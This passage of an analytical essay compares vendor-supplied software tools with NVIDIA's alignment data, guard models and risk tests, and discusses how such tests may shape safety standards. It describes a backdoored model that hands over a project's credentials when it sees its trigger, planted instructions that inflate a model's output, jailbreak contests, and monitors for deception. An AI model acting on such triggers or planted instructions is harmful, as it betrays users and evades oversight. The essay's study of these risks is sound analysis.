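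PyTorch also moved to a neutral host in September 2022, when the Linux Foundation took it over from Meta. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA joined Meta as founding members (Linux Foundation, 2022). The board handles business matters, and individual maintainers make the technical decisions (PyTorch, 2022). Researchers had chosen PyTorch three years earlier, so neutral hosting can't explain their choice, but it may have made Google more willing to build on a competitor's framework.

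Some researchers lost out whichever framework won, because calculations that need derivatives of derivatives could run far more slowly in both TensorFlow and PyTorch than in software designed for them. The Gradient asks how many new ideas researchers abandon because no framework makes them easy to express. Hooker makes a similar argument about hardware, but nobody can measure how much research is lost this way because the papers were never written.

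### OpenCV

Intel began OpenCV, a free library for computer vision, in 1999 and released the first version in 2000. Gary Bradski, who started the project there, later explained in a textbook that more vision software would increase demand for fast processors, which was worth more to Intel than selling a library. Catanzaro gives the same reasoning for Nemotron. Intel chose a permissive licence so companies could build OpenCV into products without publishing their own code.

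The library became the usual starting point for students, robotics teams and many companies. Its face detector is the part most relevant to alignment. Paul Viola and Michael Jones, who didn't work for Intel, had published a fast method for finding faces in 2001. Intel's researchers implemented it and added files of pre-trained detectors, so a programmer could find faces with a few lines of code and no photographs of their own. The detectors had learned from pictures the researchers picked, and so reflected their choices about what a typical face looks like. If a detector missed some people's faces more often than others', a developer who tested it only on colleagues might not notice.

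Companies that sold vision software had to compete with Intel's OpenCV, which was free. Rival chipmakers had less reason to complain. OpenCV ran faster with IPP, a library of fast routines that Intel sold separately, but IPP did not put other companies' processors at a disadvantage in Fog's tests, and anyone could change OpenCV's code.

Intel's involvement in OpenCV shrank in the mid-2000s. Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory, then supported much of the work, and a non-profit foundation took over in 2012. In 2016 Intel bought Itseez, the company that employed many of the main developers. OpenCV stayed free and kept running on other companies' hardware. But it gained support for running neural networks with Intel's software in 2018, and the equivalent for NVIDIA's GPUs came at the end of 2019, mostly through the work of a student on a summer programme. A chip maker that employs the maintainers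 can evidently get its own features in first, though Intel either couldn't or didn't try to keep NVIDIA's out.

The trained face detectors stayed in use through all these changes of management. Researchers had much better methods by the mid-2010s, but tutorials still used Intel's old files because they were small, fast and already installed.

### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is more like an alignment recipe than a compiler is, because it is a set of working rules. In 2001 worms such as Code Red spread through Microsoft's products, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security before new features. Microsoft made the SDL compulsory for most of its software in 2004. It later published the method and several supporting tools for anyone to use for free.

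The SDL sets out what developers should do at each stage of a project. During design, they list the ways someone might attack the product. While programming, they avoid a set of banned functions that often lead to security holes. They then test the program with deliberately malformed input, and a security team reviews it before release. One banned function, strcpy, copies text without checking that it fits into the space available, and an attacker can sometimes use the overflow to take control of the computer. Microsoft published the list of banned functions with safer replacements, so outsiders could read each rule and reject any they disagreed with.

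Microsoft had some evidence that its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) worked. By its own count, researchers disclosed 66 security flaws in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP, which was released before the SDL existed. Vista differed from XP in many other ways, and far fewer people used it at first, so the SDL may explain only part of the difference.

Small developers probably found the method hardest to follow, because it relied on security specialists and long gaps between releases. Microsoft later published a version for teams that release software every few weeks. Other groups offered alternatives, such as BSIMM, which first appeared in 2009 and describes what a range of companies do about security instead of prescribing one company's method.

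The first part of ISO/IEC 27034, an international standard for application security, was published in 2011 with an annex that uses Microsoft's SDL as a case study of how a company can match an existing process to the standard. Microsoft declared in 2013 that its own process conformed. People sometimes describe the standard as the SDL turned into a standard, but the annex is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements, and a company can conform without using the SDL. Being the case study was still valuable to Microsoft, since a security manager who had to apply an abstract standard would naturally look at the one company whose process was already in it.

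### Comparing the cases

| Tool | Could a second supplier run it? | Who controlled changes? | Did a neutral body host it? | Could users easily see harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA and cuDNN | No, rivals had to write their own | NVIDIA | No | Partly: speed was easy to measure, but ideas that nobody tried were invisible |
| Intel's compiler | Yes, but programs often ran slowly | Intel | No | Partly: speed was easy to measure, but the cause stayed hidden for years |
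| TensorFlow | Yes | Google | No | Yes, users met its problems every day |
| PyTorch | Yes | Meta's team, then a wider group of maintainers | From 2022 | Yes |
| OpenCV | Yes | Intel, then independent maintainers, many of whom later worked for Intel again | From 2012 | Yes for speed, no for mistakes in the trained detectors |
| SDL | Yes, any company could follow it | Microsoft | No, though an ISO standard used it as an example | Slowly, as people found security flaws |

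TensorFlow lost its lead fastest, and only its users could both see the problem and switch easily. CUDA has kept its position longest, and a second supplier had to rebuild the tool before customers could switch. That work is still going on for AMD's chips, as described in the previous section. Intel's compiler falls between TensorFlow and CUDA. Programmers always had other compilers available, but most had no reason to switch while they blamed AMD's chips for the problem.

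Neutral hosting seems to matter less for a tool's adoption than one might expect. OpenCV and PyTorch were popular before foundations took charge of them, while OpenCL began with an open standards body but failed in deep learning. A neutral host may be more useful for keeping a tool open once it is the default.

These cases are all famous, so they make vendors look more powerful than they are. Many companies have given away tools that almost nobody used, and historians of computing seldom write about those tools. SteerLM may also end up little-used.

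### Where the analogy breaks down

Anyone can time a program. If it takes 13 seconds on one computer and 10 on another, a few runs are enough to establish the difference. A weak alignment technique might cause a problem in one answer out of a thousand, and only for certain kinds of request. Testing a model on 1,000 dangerous prompts without finding a single bad answer would not rule this out. If $p$ is the true rate of bad answers, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{1000}$, and this stays above 5% as long as

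$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The model could therefore still fail on about three such prompts in every thousand. Comparing two techniques takes even more testing. A team would have to test each model on about 23,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of telling a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% one. Those prompts would also have to resemble what people ask after release, including people looking for weaknesses.

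The people harmed may also be different. Slow software annoys its users, who complain or buy something else. If a model helps a burglar open somebody's door, the user is satisfied, and the victim has probably never heard of the company that trained the model. The pressure that drove researchers away from TensorFlow would be much weaker in such cases, though it should work better for excessive refusals, which do annoy users.

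The Intel case shows that measuring a difference, even in speed, doesn't reveal its cause. Thousands of people must have noticed that certain programs ran slowly on AMD's processors, but they couldn't tell why. Fog had already traced the slowdown to Intel's dispatcher, and in 2010 he confirmed it by changing only the name that a processor reported. The nearest equivalent in alignment is to train one base model twice, with the same budget, and change only the dataset or technique. NVIDIA did this when it compared HelpSteer2 with HH-RLHF. Outsiders can run more of these experiments because NVIDIA publishes the data, whereas Fog had to work out how a closed product behaved.

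Alignment methods also change much faster than compilers did. Intel's biased dispatcher was in use for almost two decades. NVIDIA stopped maintaining NeMo-Aligner about a year after publishing the paper describing it, and DPO, GRPO and DAPO all appeared within two years of one another. This makes a poor technique less likely to last. But teams also have less time to study each technique before the next arrives, so they may rely more on whatever recipe the vendor currently recommends.

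Data doesn't go out of date as quickly. A dataset of human preferences works with any technique that learns from comparisons, including future ones. Researchers still use Anthropic's HH-RLHF from 2022, even though the models that generated its answers are obsolete.

### What the cases predict for alignment tools

No single case matches everything NVIDIA gives away. Training libraries such as NeMo RL most resemble TensorFlow because the code is open, one company controls it, and users who find it awkward can switch to a competitor without changing chips. We would therefore expect these libraries to have little lasting influence on developers, which fits what happened to NeMo-Aligner and SteerLM. NVIDIA's kernels and number formats are more like cuDNN and should stay influential for longer, but they have little to do with what a model refuses or permits.

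Preference data, reward models and guard models most closely resemble OpenCV's face detectors. In both cases a chip maker trained or collected something that others could have made at some expense, and gave it away in a form that took minutes to use. If the detectors are a guide, such files can remain in use after better ones exist and after the company that made them has moved on to other work. HelpSteer3 should therefore still appear in training mixtures several years from now, even if NVIDIA has replaced NeMo RL by then. This prediction would be wrong if developers regularly switched to newer data, or if cheap synthetic data made old human judgements not worth keeping.

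Intel's purchase of Itseez, the company of OpenCV's developers, is the best precedent for NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face. It suggests that TRL would stay free and keep working on other chips, but that features for NVIDIA's hardware might arrive earlier. The precedent may be too reassuring, because a foundation already supported OpenCV when Intel bought Itseez, while NVIDIA would own both TRL and the site where many developers look for models and data. Developers could copy TRL's code and continue it elsewhere, but it would be much harder to copy a site that so many developers already use.

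Intel's compiler affected both the products and the benchmarks that people used to compare them. The same could happen in alignment if a company trained its model on a chip maker's safety data, filtered it with the chip maker's guard model and then measured the result with the chip maker's test. The model might score well mainly because all three contain the same idea of harm. There is no evidence that NVIDIA has built a hidden bias like Intel's into its alignment tools. Fog advised never trusting a benchmark unless its code was open and it was built with a neutral compiler. The equivalent for alignment would be a test whose prompts and labels came from someone other than the supplier of the training data.

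NVIDIA's risk tests most resemble Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), since other companies can read, copy and alter both methods. Seven years after Microsoft made the SDL compulsory for its own staff, an international standard included it as an example, not a requirement. If the risk tests followed the same path, NVIDIA's influence would come mostly from having a detailed example ready when others write the rules.

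## Do chip makers' risk tests become the industry's safety standards?

A company's test can become an industry standard even if no law requires it. Usually someone first draws up a list of risks, and others find the list useful. Specialists write tests for those risks, suppliers run the tests on their products, and customers begin to ask for the results. A standards body or regulator may then adopt the tests, or write rules that assume they are already in use.

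In 2004 the big card companies combined their separate security rules into one standard, PCI DSS. Banks made shops follow it as a condition of taking cards, and in 2009 Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that take cards there to comply. The card companies could insist on the standard because they ran the networks. NVIDIA can't make people who download a model run its tests, so the tests will spread only if suppliers and customers want them. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle also relied on persuasion, and it entered an international standard only as an example.

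*Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) describes how a model's intended use determines which risks matter, and therefore what a company should measure, reduce and monitor. Invented facts are a serious risk when a model summarises search results, but may not matter when it suggests plots for a novel. If nobody lists a risk, it may never get a test, and suppliers then have no score to improve.

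### The risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft listed

In October 2026 NVIDIA and Microsoft published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that it divides the risks into 30 types under five headings:

- cybersecurity
- data protection
- content
- human and AI interaction
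- bias

The two companies argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model more or less risky, but it does change who has to supply the safeguards. A company that rents a closed model often gets filters and security monitoring from the provider, while a company that downloads an open one may get only the files.

None of the five headings mentions deception by the model, reward hacking or loss of control, which are central concerns in AI safety research. An insurer's claims assistant would be deceptive if it told a supervisor it had checked a document it never opened. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the job properly, for example by rejecting every claim to close them quickly. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Some of the 30 narrower types may touch on these problems, and deception would fit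 under human and AI interaction. But a manager who reads only the headings would probably think of hackers, leaked records and offensive answers.

That emphasis suits an insurer with an ordinary chatbot, but it is less suited to alignment research's more ambitious goal of keeping very capable systems under human control. Microsoft takes that goal seriously elsewhere. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, refers to "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and recommends that high-consequence systems have an externally controlled brake that can pause or shut down unauthorised activity. If the enterprise guidance became the usual checklist, companies might see loss of control as a problem only for governments and frontier labs.

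Tests of behaviour can easily miss tampering, so the guidance also tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should check where a model file came from before they test what it does. For this check, the publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The company recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key. A change to a single weight would make the check fail. If a model has no signature, the company should record that as an unresolved risk.

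Markovic describes an experiment that shows why this matters. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, needed only public data, a freely available model and one rented GPU to build a small model with a hidden backdoor. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex programming tool and saw its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. If such a trigger were a random string of eight lower-case letters and digits, there would be

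$$36^8 \approx 2.8 \text{ trillion}$$

possibilities, so even a million test prompts would almost certainly miss it. A signature would reveal that someone had tampered with the file after publication, but not that the original publisher had hidden the backdoor.

### Tools for running the tests

NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026. According to IT之家, it combines shared definitions of risk, ways to measure each one, and post-training techniques for reducing them. Companies are supposed to use it to find a model's weaknesses, correct them through training, and test the model again.

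Other companies supply some of the parts. Cisco has contributed models and tools for checking code, detecting tool calls, protecting personal information, tracing where a model came from and filtering content. Goodfire, which studies how neural networks work internally, is working with NVIDIA on a monitor to detect harmful intentions in a model's internal calculations.

Goodfire's monitor could help detect deception, because a model's internal calculations may show signs of it even when the answer looks innocent. NVIDIA could remove a common obstacle to such methods by also making those calculations easy to read in its software for fast text generation. The monitor is still in development, so nobody can yet say how often it would catch a deceptive model or raise a false alarm.

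NVIDIA already had a testing tool called garak. The computer scientist Leon Derczynski started it in 2023 while working at a university. He later joined NVIDIA, which now maintains it and publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence. NVIDIA thus adopted a tool that began elsewhere, much as it adopted RLHF and GRPO.

garak sends a model prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, then uses a separate program to look for that failure in the answers. It repeats each prompt several times, because a model may answer differently on each attempt, and reports the share of attempts that the model passed. One of its tests asks for help with a programming task and checks whether the answer relies on software packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. Other tests hide instructions in encoded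 text, or try to make the model repeat passages from its training data.

The tool works with many companies' models and doesn't require NVIDIA's chips. But it only measures failures, and someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. A 2% failure rate might be tolerable for a model that drafts advertisements and alarming for one that can issue refunds. A standard has to set that limit or specify who does, so a chip maker could supply every test in a standard without having a say in the limit.

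### Scale AI's study

The best evidence that the list has influenced anyone's work is a study Scale AI published on the day NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench. Scale AI is an NVIDIA partner that sells post-training services for Nemotron models and supplied annotators for the HelpSteer datasets. It chose four risks from the October list because open models did badly on them or no public test for them existed.

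A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so Scale AI paired dangerous requests with similar ones the model should answer. The table shows the main results. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Risk | Nemotron 3.5 model | What Scale AI measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse | Lightning, thinking on | Risk score (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |
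| Adversarial misuse | Lightning, thinking off | Risk score (lower is better) | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| AI profiling | Bolt, thinking off | Profiling requests declined | 8% | 59% |
| Excessive token generation | Bolt | Planted instructions ignored | 47% | 93% |
| Overreliance | Lightning, thinking on | Missing facts pointed out | 86% | – |
| Overreliance | Lightning, thinking off | Missing facts pointed out | 37% | – |

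Scale AI trained models against three of the four risks. It measured the fourth, overreliance, but did not train against it, so the last two rows have no result after training. Scale AI's companion post, *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), describes closing the gap between 86% and 37% as a task for further training.

Scale AI used its own benchmark, FORTRESS, to test the model against adversarial misuse, where a user disguises a dangerous request. The benchmark has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. Scale AI began with supervised fine-tuning on prompts written by its red team, which lowered the model's risk score with thinking on from 25.8 to 20.8 without increasing refusals. After it added artificial tasks and direct preference optimization, the score fell to 15.3, but the share of harmless prompts the model refused rose from 8.0% to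 12.5%.

The value of the later stages depends on who uses the model. Suppose analysts at a defence agency send 100 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones that look similar. If the FORTRESS scores applied exactly to these requests, and the risk score equalled the percentage of dangerous requests that got a harmful answer, SFT would prevent 5 harmful answers. The later stages would prevent another 5.5 but cause 45 more refusals of harmless requests, or about eight for each harmful answer prevented. An agency worried about chemical weapons might accept that tradeoff, but a newspaper that researches the same subjects probably wouldn't.

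Thinking made more difference than training. Even after training, Lightning had a risk score of 38.1 with thinking off, worse than its score of 25.8 with thinking on before training. A company that switches thinking off to save computing could lose more safety than Scale AI's training provides. The safer setting here also uses more computing, as a sceptic of NVIDIA's motives might expect, but the result is still useful.

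A chip maker that wanted customers to waste computing, however, would be unlikely to list excessive token generation as a risk. Attackers can plant instructions in an email or support ticket that make a model write far more than it needs to, which raises the owner's bill. Scale AI reports that training Bolt to ignore these instructions cut the cost of running it by more than 70%, presumably on tasks that contained them.

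AI profiling means sorting people by traits that the model guesses, such as religion or national origin. Scale AI wrote 260 requests of this kind and a lawful version of each. An employer might ask a model to rank job applicants by interview score and flag those probably born abroad. The lawful version asks only for the ranking. Scale AI trained Bolt on the problem with NVIDIA's NeMo RL library and GSPO, a training method related to GRPO.

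Bolt completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after training. It also declined 54% of profiling requests about tenant screening and enforcement, two areas Scale AI had left out of the training data, so it had learned more than how to recognise the training examples. Scale AI found small side effects, including slightly more refusals on one benchmark of harmless requests. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. That excludes the labour of the specialists who wrote the test and the engineers who ran the experiment, which almost certainly cost far more.

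The trained model declined 59% of the 260 requests but still complied with about 107, so an employer couldn't rely on it to prevent unlawful screening. The improvement is large for $186, though, which suggests that computing costs don't stop small companies from working on such problems. These companies more likely lack a good test and suitable examples.

### How much of this did the list cause?

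The profiling work is the clearest sign that a list of risks can direct safety work. The guidance included a risk for which Scale AI found no suitable public test. Within about six weeks of the guidance, Scale AI had written one and trained a model to do better on it. Other developers could now adopt the test, or at least copy its method of pairing each request with a lawful version.

FORTRESS is weaker evidence, because Scale AI had created it before the October guidance appeared and might have trained models on that problem anyway. Scale AI also had commercial reasons to adopt the list quickly. Both of its posts advertise its post-training service, and it presented the results during NVIDIA's conference in Washington. Because Scale AI is an NVIDIA partner, its quick adoption is little evidence of what an independent developer would do.

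Scale AI built both the tests and much of the training data, so the two may reflect the same people's idea of a dangerous request. Testing on two areas kept out of the training data partly addresses this, but Scale AI wrote those prompts too. A more convincing trial would use new profiling requests written by lawyers who had never seen the training data.

The study also can't show which problems received less attention because of the list. Suppose Scale AI had money for four projects, and the list led it to fund one on profiling instead of one on deception. Models would have become better at handling profiling, but the results wouldn't show the lost work on deception. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing what NVIDIA's partners and other safety teams worked on before and after October 2026. If the partners moved towards the 30 listed risks and the other teams didn't, the list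 would be the likely reason.

### NVIDIA's assessment of its own models

NVIDIA has a separate policy for the most capable models, the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which applies from August 2025. In it, the company wrote that it was not developing frontier models. It said its existing risk framework could still identify dangerous abilities as they emerged in its advanced models, and promised to review the framework regularly.

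That statement has become harder to apply since NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, because the assessment defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model. If Nemotron 4 competes with the best open models, as its developers reportedly intend, NVIDIA will have to explain either why Nemotron 4 isn't a frontier model or which extra checks it ran before release.

Policies of this kind often leave companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft, NVIDIA's partner in the October guidance, scored 25%. Several developers also measured their risk against competitors' risk, which could let standards slip across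 the industry, because each company could justify releasing a model by showing that it was no more dangerous than one a competitor had already released.

### One company as supplier and examiner

NVIDIA now sells the chips, publishes models that run on them, helps write the tests for those models and supplies tools to correct the faults the tests find. Each of these may be useful, but together they give NVIDIA an interest in the results. The company has a reason to favor tests for risks that its Nemotron models handle well or that its products are meant to reduce.

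The advice about signatures is an example. According to NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* page, the company audits and signs the models it distributes through NIM, its packaged deployment service. Customers who follow the guidance therefore have a reason to choose NIM over an unsigned copy from elsewhere. IT之家 reports that they can also use NIM to deploy a model they have retrained with Model Risk Bench. Signing is still good advice, and any publisher can sign its models without NVIDIA. But NIM is the layer that ties customers most closely to NVIDIA's chips, so the company may gain from the advice even if customers could follow it more cheaply elsewhere.

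NVIDIA also has a political interest in showing that companies can manage the risks of open models. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reports that NVIDIA and Microsoft signed a July 2026 letter to American policymakers. The letter warned against "premature restrictions on open models", as quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *open weights open questions the letter that redrew the ai policy fight*. OpenAI and Google also signed within a day of its release, so the position isn't limited to companies that give models away. Three months after the letter, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance that put much of the responsibility on the organisations that use the models.

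Because the tests are open, anyone who suspects that one favours NVIDIA's Nemotron models can read it, change it or run it on a competitor's model. Several companies wrote the tests, but that gives less protection against bias because their interests are similar. Microsoft signed the same letter, Cisco sells security products and Scale AI sells post-training. None of them has an obvious reason to add a test that would discourage companies from using open models at all.

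NVIDIA's other alliances have a similar membership. Sweezy (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*, reports that Microsoft, IBM and Dell joined a group that NVIDIA launched in July to build open defensive tools, while OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out. Daws (2026), in *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform*, reports that in September NVIDIA and more than 100 partners launched a safety platform for AI agents that includes hardware monitoring, which ties it more closely to chips.

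Outsiders could check for favouritism by comparing a chip maker's lead on its own test with its lead on someone else's. If $L$ is the lead over a particular rival, the home advantage is

$$H = L_{\text{own test}} - L_{\text{independent test}}$$

NVIDIA's guard model, AegisGuard, scored 0.095 higher than Meta's Llama Guard 3 on NVIDIA's own test but 0.018 lower on OpenAI's, a swing of 0.113. This may be because NVIDIA's test and guard model use the same definition of harm, not because anyone rigged the test. A regulator that adopted the test would also adopt that definition.

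Researchers should repeat the calculation with several rivals and several outside tests, because AegisGuard had no such advantage over Ai2's WildGuard when the comparison used OpenAI's test. They could do the same for Nemotron once enough outsiders have run Model Risk Bench. Scale AI reports that two Nemotron 3.5 models gave fewer harmful responses on FORTRESS than comparable models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. That result would be much more persuasive if the models had a similar lead on tests by people with no connection to NVIDIA.

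### Independent tests and lists

Two years earlier, the US standards agency, NIST, had published its own list of risks in its July 2024 profile for generative AI, which a public working group helped to prepare. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints an abridged version. The profile's twelve risks include information security, data privacy, harmful bias, dangerous or hateful content, and problems in how people and AI systems work together, such as trusting a system too much. All five of NVIDIA and Microsoft's headings therefore have a close equivalent in NIST's list, which is good evidence that the two companies mostly followed what a public body had already agreed.

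But NIST suggests actions and doesn't supply prompts for a company to run. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, complain that high-level standards lack concrete guidance. They propose a single set of controls that would satisfy several laws and frameworks. An engineer who needs test results quickly will look for something to download, and NVIDIA offers it. NVIDIA could follow NIST on which risks matter and still have a lot of influence over what counts as a good score on each.

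MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers a safety test that doesn't belong to any one supplier. It launched the test, AILuminate, in December 2024 with about 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. It keeps the half it uses for official grades secret so that developers can't train on those prompts. Most grades depend on how a model compares with a reference based on other available models, so a "good" grade partly reflects how safe those models are. Chip makers have a say in MLCommons too, since NVIDIA is a member and the consortium also runs MLPerf, the best-known speed test for AI chips.

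Secret safety tests are harder to cheat on than published ones. A developer could easily include a published test in its training data, either by accident or to get a better score. Scale AI dealt with a similar problem when it tested a research agent built on Nemotron. It checked more than 54,000 runs for web pages that had copied the benchmark's answers, and blocked the copies it found. But publishing tests lets customers see what they are relying on, so a good standard would probably include both public examples and a hidden set for the final result.

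Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs open competitions in which people attack AI models. In a 2025 contest held with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. People keep inventing new attacks, so developers can't prepare just by defending against a fixed list. However, the results are harder to repeat, because a model scores worse when its attackers are more skilled. Gray Swan also sells a filter that protects models, so like NVIDIA, it offers both a test and a remedy.

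The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are turning them into detailed standards. Once the EU has officially recognised a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. Companies can send experts to the committees through national standards bodies, and an expert who brings a working test has an advantage over one who only objects to other proposals.

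| Source | Who chooses the questions | Can developers see them? | Chip makers' role | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Risk Bench | NVIDIA and partners | Yes | NVIDIA leads | None |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Only some of them | Several are members | None |
| Gray Swan's contests | People who attack the models | Not in advance | None needed | None |
| NIST's profile | Suggests actions but has no test questions | – | Could take part in public consultation | Voluntary |
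| European standards | Committees of experts, who mostly write requirements | Yes, once published | Can send experts | Can support a legal presumption |

Researchers outside the chip makers also study open models. Rudzicz, Pelrine and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, note that open weights make research and testing easier but risk management harder in other ways. One of them works at Hugging Face and would become an NVIDIA employee if NVIDIA bought the company and he stayed. Ordinary hiring and acquisitions can reduce researchers' independence from chip makers, as garak's history also shows.

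Companies can use more than one list of risks. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* describes a free tool that gathers lists from different organisations, shows which entries are related and lets users add their own. If someone added the October list, an insurer could look up "overreliance" and find the related entry in NIST's profile. Tools like this make it easier to replace a vendor's test with an independent one for the same risk, much as vLLM makes it easier to replace NIM.

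### What buyers and lawmakers might ask for

Customers may have more influence than standards committees in the next year or two. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, warns that a company running an open model itself may have no provider to cover its losses from harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers. An insurer that rents a closed model may have a contract that splits the cost of a lawsuit with the provider. If the insurer instead downloads Nemotron and hires a small firm to adapt it, the insurer could have to pay the full cost, so asking that firm for test results would be a cheap precaution.

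Only a few customers need to insist. Suppose it costs a supplier $20,000 to run a set of tests, and each contract it loses costs $200,000 in profit. With 20 prospective customers, the supplier should expect to recover the cost if each has just a 0.5% chance of leaving over missing results:

$$20 \times 0.005 \times \$200{,}000 = \$20{,}000$$

Once the supplier has the results, it can send them to every other customer with almost no extra work, so those customers have little reason not to ask for them. The same is true of any test, including AILuminate. A chip maker benefits only if the early customers happen to ask for its test, perhaps because it came with the model.

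There is little sign yet that many customers are asking for these tests. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) argues that organisations adopt open models for lower costs, privacy and control, but that many neglect the risks. Formal recognition as a framework may also mean little. LatticeFlow AI's *NVIDIA / Trustworthy AI Safety Recipe*, an entry in a catalogue of compliance frameworks, lists an earlier NVIDIA safety method as an industry framework. But the entry contains no risks, controls or tests, so an auditor couldn't use it to pass or fail a model.

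American law could change this, but probably not by adopting Model Risk Bench as it stands. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department, which already includes NIST, and set up evaluations of frontier AI. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December. NVIDIA and Microsoft designed their tests for companies that deploy open models, while the bills mainly concern what the most advanced developers build.

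Creating a regulator also doesn't settle who writes the safety tests. The regulator could write them itself, pay an organisation such as Gray Swan to write them, or accept tests that companies already use. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory might find it easiest to start with that laboratory's own tests. NVIDIA would have a better chance of supplying some of the tests if Nemotron 4 became a frontier model, or if Congress later extended the rules to companies that adapt open models.

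In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, but says that governments "need not build this capacity from scratch". It wants governments to use the standards and practices emerging across industry and to involve companies' experts from the start, while governments keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. This would save time, since companies know a great deal about testing models. It would also give companies that already have tests an early say in the rules, including the company that wrote the October guidance with NVIDIA.

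A regulator could limit that influence by using vendors' tests for practice and setting its own pass marks. It would also need its own unpublished questions, including some on deception and loss of control. Otherwise a developer could pass by training its model on the published tests, without making the model any safer.
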